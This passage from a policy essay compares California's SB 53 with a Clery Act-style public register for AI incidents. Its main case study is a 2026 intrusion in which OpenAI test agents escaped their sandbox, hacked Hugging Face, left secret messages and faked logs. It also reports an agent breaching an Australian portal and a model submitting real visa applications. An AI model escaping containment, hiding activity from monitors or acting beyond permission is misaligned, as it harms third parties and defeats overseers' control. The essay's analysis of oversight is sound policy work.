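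Insurers could use the figures to set premiums. If a developer with twice the incident rate had to pay twice the premium, its finance department would have a reason to care about safety even if it never read the incident reports. Insurers currently have little data to work with, and the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from companies' policies. They would need better data to price cover sensibly, though serious incidents may be too rare to support precise premiums for each developer.

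Journalists can reach people who would never open the register. Most students in the national survey hadn't read their college's annual report, but most had read a flyer or an article. Reporters can do the same for AI incidents only if entries name the company, and California's summaries will be anonymised.

### People who cannot switch supplier

The job applicants whom the faulty recruitment software rejected were not its customers, so they couldn't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. The same is true of a man who loses his savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, or a hospital whose systems another company's AI agent breaks into.

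Bui contrasts pollution with food. A shopper who reads that a snack is high in fat can avoid it, but a factory's neighbours usually don't buy its products, and its customers don't breathe its fumes. Researchers disagree about whether the neighbours react to the figures. Earlier work that Bui cites found no effect of the inventory on house prices in Massachusetts, while Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when new figures came out.

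A register protects these victims only if someone who does have a choice acts on the figures. An employer can drop the recruitment software, and will want to if the law holds it responsible for discrimination. If the employer faces no such risk, it may read of 3,000 unfair rejections and renew its contract anyway, because the software is cheap and the harm falls on the rejected applicants. Publishing the figures can't replace liability in cases like this, but it can help a victim find out whom to sue.

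People who can't switch to another provider can still complain, and sometimes that is enough to change what an organisation does. American households can rarely change their water supplier. Since the late 1990s, suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on water quality, and larger ones have had to mail it to them. *The impacts of the "right to know"*, a 2008 study by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that larger suppliers that had to mail the reports committed 30% to 44% fewer violations as a result.

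Suppliers test their own water, so some of that improvement could again reflect changes in reporting rather than in water quality. Still, the finding supports sending information directly to the people affected. If employers had to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, they could use the same notice to name the software and explain where to find its record in the register. A rejected applicant could then take that record to a lawyer or her representative in the legislature.

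### When more reports look like more danger

Disclosure can also discourage the behaviour it is supposed to encourage, because a college that makes reporting easier publishes a higher count. In the national survey, 51% of students said crime prevention material and programmes had made them more likely to report a crime, so a college that ran them well could expect its reported crime figures to rise.

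Some experts therefore treat a high number in the table as a good sign. Van Vliet quotes Diane Moyer, a former legal director of the Pennsylvania Coalition Against Rape, who urged parents to choose the colleges with the most reported sexual assaults because those were probably the most aware of the problem. This is also a mistake, because a high number can mean that a college is open about assaults or that it has a lot of them, and parents can't tell which from the Clery table.

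A student survey can help show whether a rise in reports reflects more assaults or more reporting. Suppose a college receives 40 reports in a year when a survey suggests there were 200 assaults. Two years later, it receives 54 reports and the survey suggests 180 assaults. Reports have risen by 35%, but assaults have fallen by 10% and the share that victims report has gone from 20% to 30%. Van Vliet regards more reports and fewer assaults as the ideal combination, and found few studies that had followed both over time. In 2022 Congress told the Department of Education to develop a standard survey that colleges would have to run every two years, which could eventually provide estimates of how many assaults occur.

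In 2014 the English health service tried to reward openness directly by rating hospitals on its website for "open and honest reporting". About one in five hospitals got a poor rating for seeming to report too little. This approach embarrasses hospitals for under-reporting rather than for reporting honestly, which is an improvement, although a hospital could presumably raise its rating by filing many trivial reports.

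An AI register could use versions of both remedies. The second measurement could come from the random log audits, if the auditors published how often they found an unauthorised entry. If a company's reports rose while the auditors' rate fell, that would be good evidence that the company was getting better at noticing incidents rather than worse at preventing them.

Splitting the count by severity would also help readers tell better reporting from a real rise in incidents, because a death or a hospital stay is much harder to overlook than a minor fault. If a company opened a better complaints channel and its minor incidents rose from 40 to 120 while its serious ones stayed at about four, the new channel would be the most likely explanation for the rise. If serious incidents also tripled but usage did not, customers would be right to worry.

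## One incident under two rules: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. No one had told the agents to do this. The intrusion injured no one, and both companies have published accounts of it, so it is a good case for comparing SB 53 with a rule modelled on the Clery Act.

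### The intrusion by date

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. According to its disclosure of the incident (OpenAI, 2026), it had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, and had confined the models to a test environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

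| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and tightens its controls, then resumes testing |
| 10 July | Agents start getting into Hugging Face accounts, and soon afterwards its internal systems |
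| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, not realising that its own agents were responsible. It found out four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

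The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. About 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites METR's investigation. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

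### Why SB 53 probably didn't apply

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI analysis (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), points out that three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused no such harm. Only the fourth kind, which covers models that deceive their developer, could apply, and an event must meet all three of its conditions.

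One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing or had just tried everything that might solve the task. The evidence for deception is now stronger. METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

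The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

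Finally, the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and this intrusion fell far short of 50 casualties. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents carried one out for days before OpenAI noticed. A company that wanted to report the incident could have made a respectable case that it qualified, though the case against was probably stronger.

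California's officials decided that the intrusion didn't qualify as reportable under SB 53. At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The models themselves did the hacking in this case, so that reasoning is harder to justify than it would be for an ordinary theft of customer data. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

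At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the office receives no reports, the high threshold makes it hard to tell whether companies are breaking the law or have had nothing to report.

The state would have learned very little from a report in any case, and the public couldn't have read it. If SB 53's 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file, two weeks after it voluntarily disclosed the incident to the public.

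New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not cover a similar intrusion in 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that none of the known breakouts in 2026 had clearly met that definition.

The European Union did receive a report, although it isn't clear that OpenAI had to send one. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the intrusion either. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidance, but that guidance isn't binding. According to Fischer and Presta, the European AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. The duty to report, though doubtful, therefore gave European officials a report they could act on.

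### The same intrusion under a Clery-style rule

Suppose a Clery-style rule for AI had been in force instead. Frontier developers would have to count every time their models entered someone else's computers without permission. They would log each case within two business days, publish a yearly table under their own names, and warn anyone in continuing danger within 24 hours of confirming it. (The 24-hour limit isn't in the Clery Act.)

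The intrusion would count under a Clery-style rule even though nobody was injured. Colleges count a burglary even if nothing is stolen, and these agents took private code. Nobody would have to decide whether the agents meant to deceive anyone, or how much they had raised the risk of a catastrophe. Hugging Face could establish that someone had broken in before anyone knew whose agents they were.

It is less obvious which company should count the intrusion. Clery usually counts crimes by where they happen, so the break-in would go in Hugging Face's table, not OpenAI's, making the victim look less safe than the developer. Under the arson rule, OpenAI would count it because the failure started in OpenAI's tests. Since the Clery rules contain precedents for both answers, a legislature would have to specify in the law which company counts the incident.

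Colleges count victims, vehicles or operations, never offenders, so the involvement of 700 agents wouldn't affect the count. The 41 servers wouldn't count as separate incidents either, because one company controls them all. In the same way, break-ins at five offices in one academic building count as a single burglary.

But OpenAI reported on 28 July that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. If different people control those accounts, then Hugging Face and the four accounts are more like five students' separate rooms, and the burglary rule gives at least five incidents. The agents had found the login details exposed in public, but that doesn't help OpenAI much, because entering through an unlocked door can still be burglary.

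Counting by cause gives a lower figure. If a single correction would have stopped all the break-ins, they count as one incident with at least five victims. However, OpenAI had already tried to correct the problem after 5 July, and the agents got back on the internet within days. Under a rule that counts a fault again if it returns after a fix, any earlier break-in with the same cause would be a separate incident. There may have been one in May, since Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website that month. The Clery-style rule would therefore certainly put the Hugging Face intrusion in the table, but the total could be one incident, two, or five or more.

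### When OpenAI knew

The rule would also have to specify when OpenAI knew enough to report. A college is responsible for what its hall advisers know, whether or not they pass it on. If test teams and on-call engineers had the same role at an AI company, OpenAI would have counted as knowing about misbehaving agents in late May and again on 27 June. According to OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July didn't know about the message board that an internal team had seen agents using in May.

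But in those weeks OpenAI's staff mostly knew about trouble inside OpenAI's own network. A college counts a burglary of its own offices, so a literal Clery rule would count break-ins by agents to restricted parts of their developer's systems. Under a register limited to intrusions into other people's computers, these would be near misses, reported through a confidential channel.

That choice might have affected what happened next. OpenAI opened its security incident on Sunday 5 July, so a log entry would have been due by Tuesday 7 July, three days before the agents began targeting Hugging Face. Whoever wrote the entry would have had to ask what the agents had done and for how long, and might have learned what the other team saw in May. A busy engineer could also have written one vague line without looking further. Still, no other part of the Clery-style rule had much chance of preventing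 the intrusion, which is a good reason to set a short deadline for near misses too, even if the public never reads those reports.

### Warnings, the table and the cost of silence

The duty to warn would have helped Hugging Face little. By the time OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, Hugging Face had already found the agents and shut them out. The most useful warning came from Hugging Face, which on 16 July advised its users to replace their access tokens (the digital keys to their accounts) and check for unusual activity. OpenAI would have met the 24-hour limit, because it contacted Hugging Face on the day it learned its agents were responsible.

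The owners of the other accounts may have waited longer. On 28 July, eight days after making the connection, OpenAI was still finding accounts that its agents had used, and it promised to keep notifying the services concerned. Under the 24-hour rule, it would have had to notify each owner as it confirmed each case, without waiting for the review to end.

The limit would have made much more difference in Australia. Fischer and Presta report that after an OpenAI agent breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

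In the yearly table, the intrusion would appear under OpenAI's name, among the figures for testing. If AI companies had the same 1 October deadline as colleges, the 2026 figures would be due on 1 October 2027, more than 14 months after the event. The log entry would be due much sooner, on Wednesday, 22 July 2026, because OpenAI made the connection that Monday.

The table would also need more than a count, because an agent that opened one stranger's account and left would count as one incident, and 700 agents that ran code on 41 servers might too. OpenAI's total for the year could well be higher. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more in September, though only those in which a model entered an outsider's system would belong in this row.

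If California's officials were right about the threshold, OpenAI could have kept quiet about the intrusion without breaking SB 53's reporting rule, and would have faced no fine. Clery's fines would have been a weak deterrent too. The maximum for leaving out five entries and one warning would have been six times $71,545, or about $429,000.

OpenAI did risk discovery, however, if it stayed silent. Hugging Face had gone to the police and had a record of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and many OpenAI employees must have known by 20 July. But speaking up brought legal scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, other states asked it to preserve documents, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. A company that saw this might decide to stay silent about a future incident if no law required a report.

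| Question | SB 53 | Clery-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does it count without an injury? | Probably not; state officials said no | Yes |
| Whose incident is it? | OpenAI's, if it counts | OpenAI's by the arson rule; Hugging Face's by the usual rule on place |
| How many incidents? | One report, if it counts | 1 by cause; at least 5 by system entered |
| Who must hear of it, and when? | Nobody; if it counts, a state office within 15 days | Those in danger within 24 hours; the public log within two business days |
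| What does the public see? | Nothing that names OpenAI | An entry that names OpenAI |
| What is the maximum fine for hiding it? | None; if it counts, $1 million | $71,545 per violation at Clery's rate |

Neither rule would have required an outside investigation, and the voluntary investigation that took place had strict limits. Mission Local reports that METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A Clery-style count would help officials choose which of these to investigate, but they couldn't learn from it why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

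### California's plans to widen reporting

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposed monitoring for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

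Monitoring is worth requiring, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and staff decided to carry on. Press accounts of the request don't mention any change to the secrecy of SB 53's reports, so the public would probably have learned nothing more even if California had agreed.

A year earlier, OpenAI had given grounds for the suspicion that its request would burden rivals. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing extra state rules, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, it wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but it is much weaker against compulsory reporting, because a small developer with no incidents has very little to report.

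On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing, and let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The announcement left open whether the public would see any of the reports.

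None of this had become law by the start of December. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare for them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The new legislature takes office on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session. He has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, which could mean covering a wider set of incidents, creating a public register, or both.

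Widening the definition would be the easier part. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as hacking, or show that a company's safety measures failed. They would also let a company send a simple notice first and a fuller report once it has dealt with the emergency. The Hugging Face intrusion meets all three criteria. But "unexpected" is a matter of opinion, and a company that wanted to stay quiet could claim to have expected almost anything. It would find it much harder to dispute that someone or something had entered a system without authorisation.

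### Proposals in Washington

The federal government has moved towards having companies report incidents to officials. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and hacks to the government. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a breakout.

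The task force was responding to a different sort of incident. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. A register that counted only break-ins would have omitted this incident, because anyone may fill in a public form. To include it, the register would need a second category for actions that a model takes in the outside world without permission, and that category would be harder to define than trespass.

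*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) blames the year's failures on badly built test environments and argues that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

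The proposals would treat a case like Hugging Face's differently. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which wouldn't by itself have stopped an intrusion by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Those evaluators might have heard about the alert of 27 June, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for its losses. But none of these provisions requires companies to report incidents, and none would by itself let the public see a company's record.
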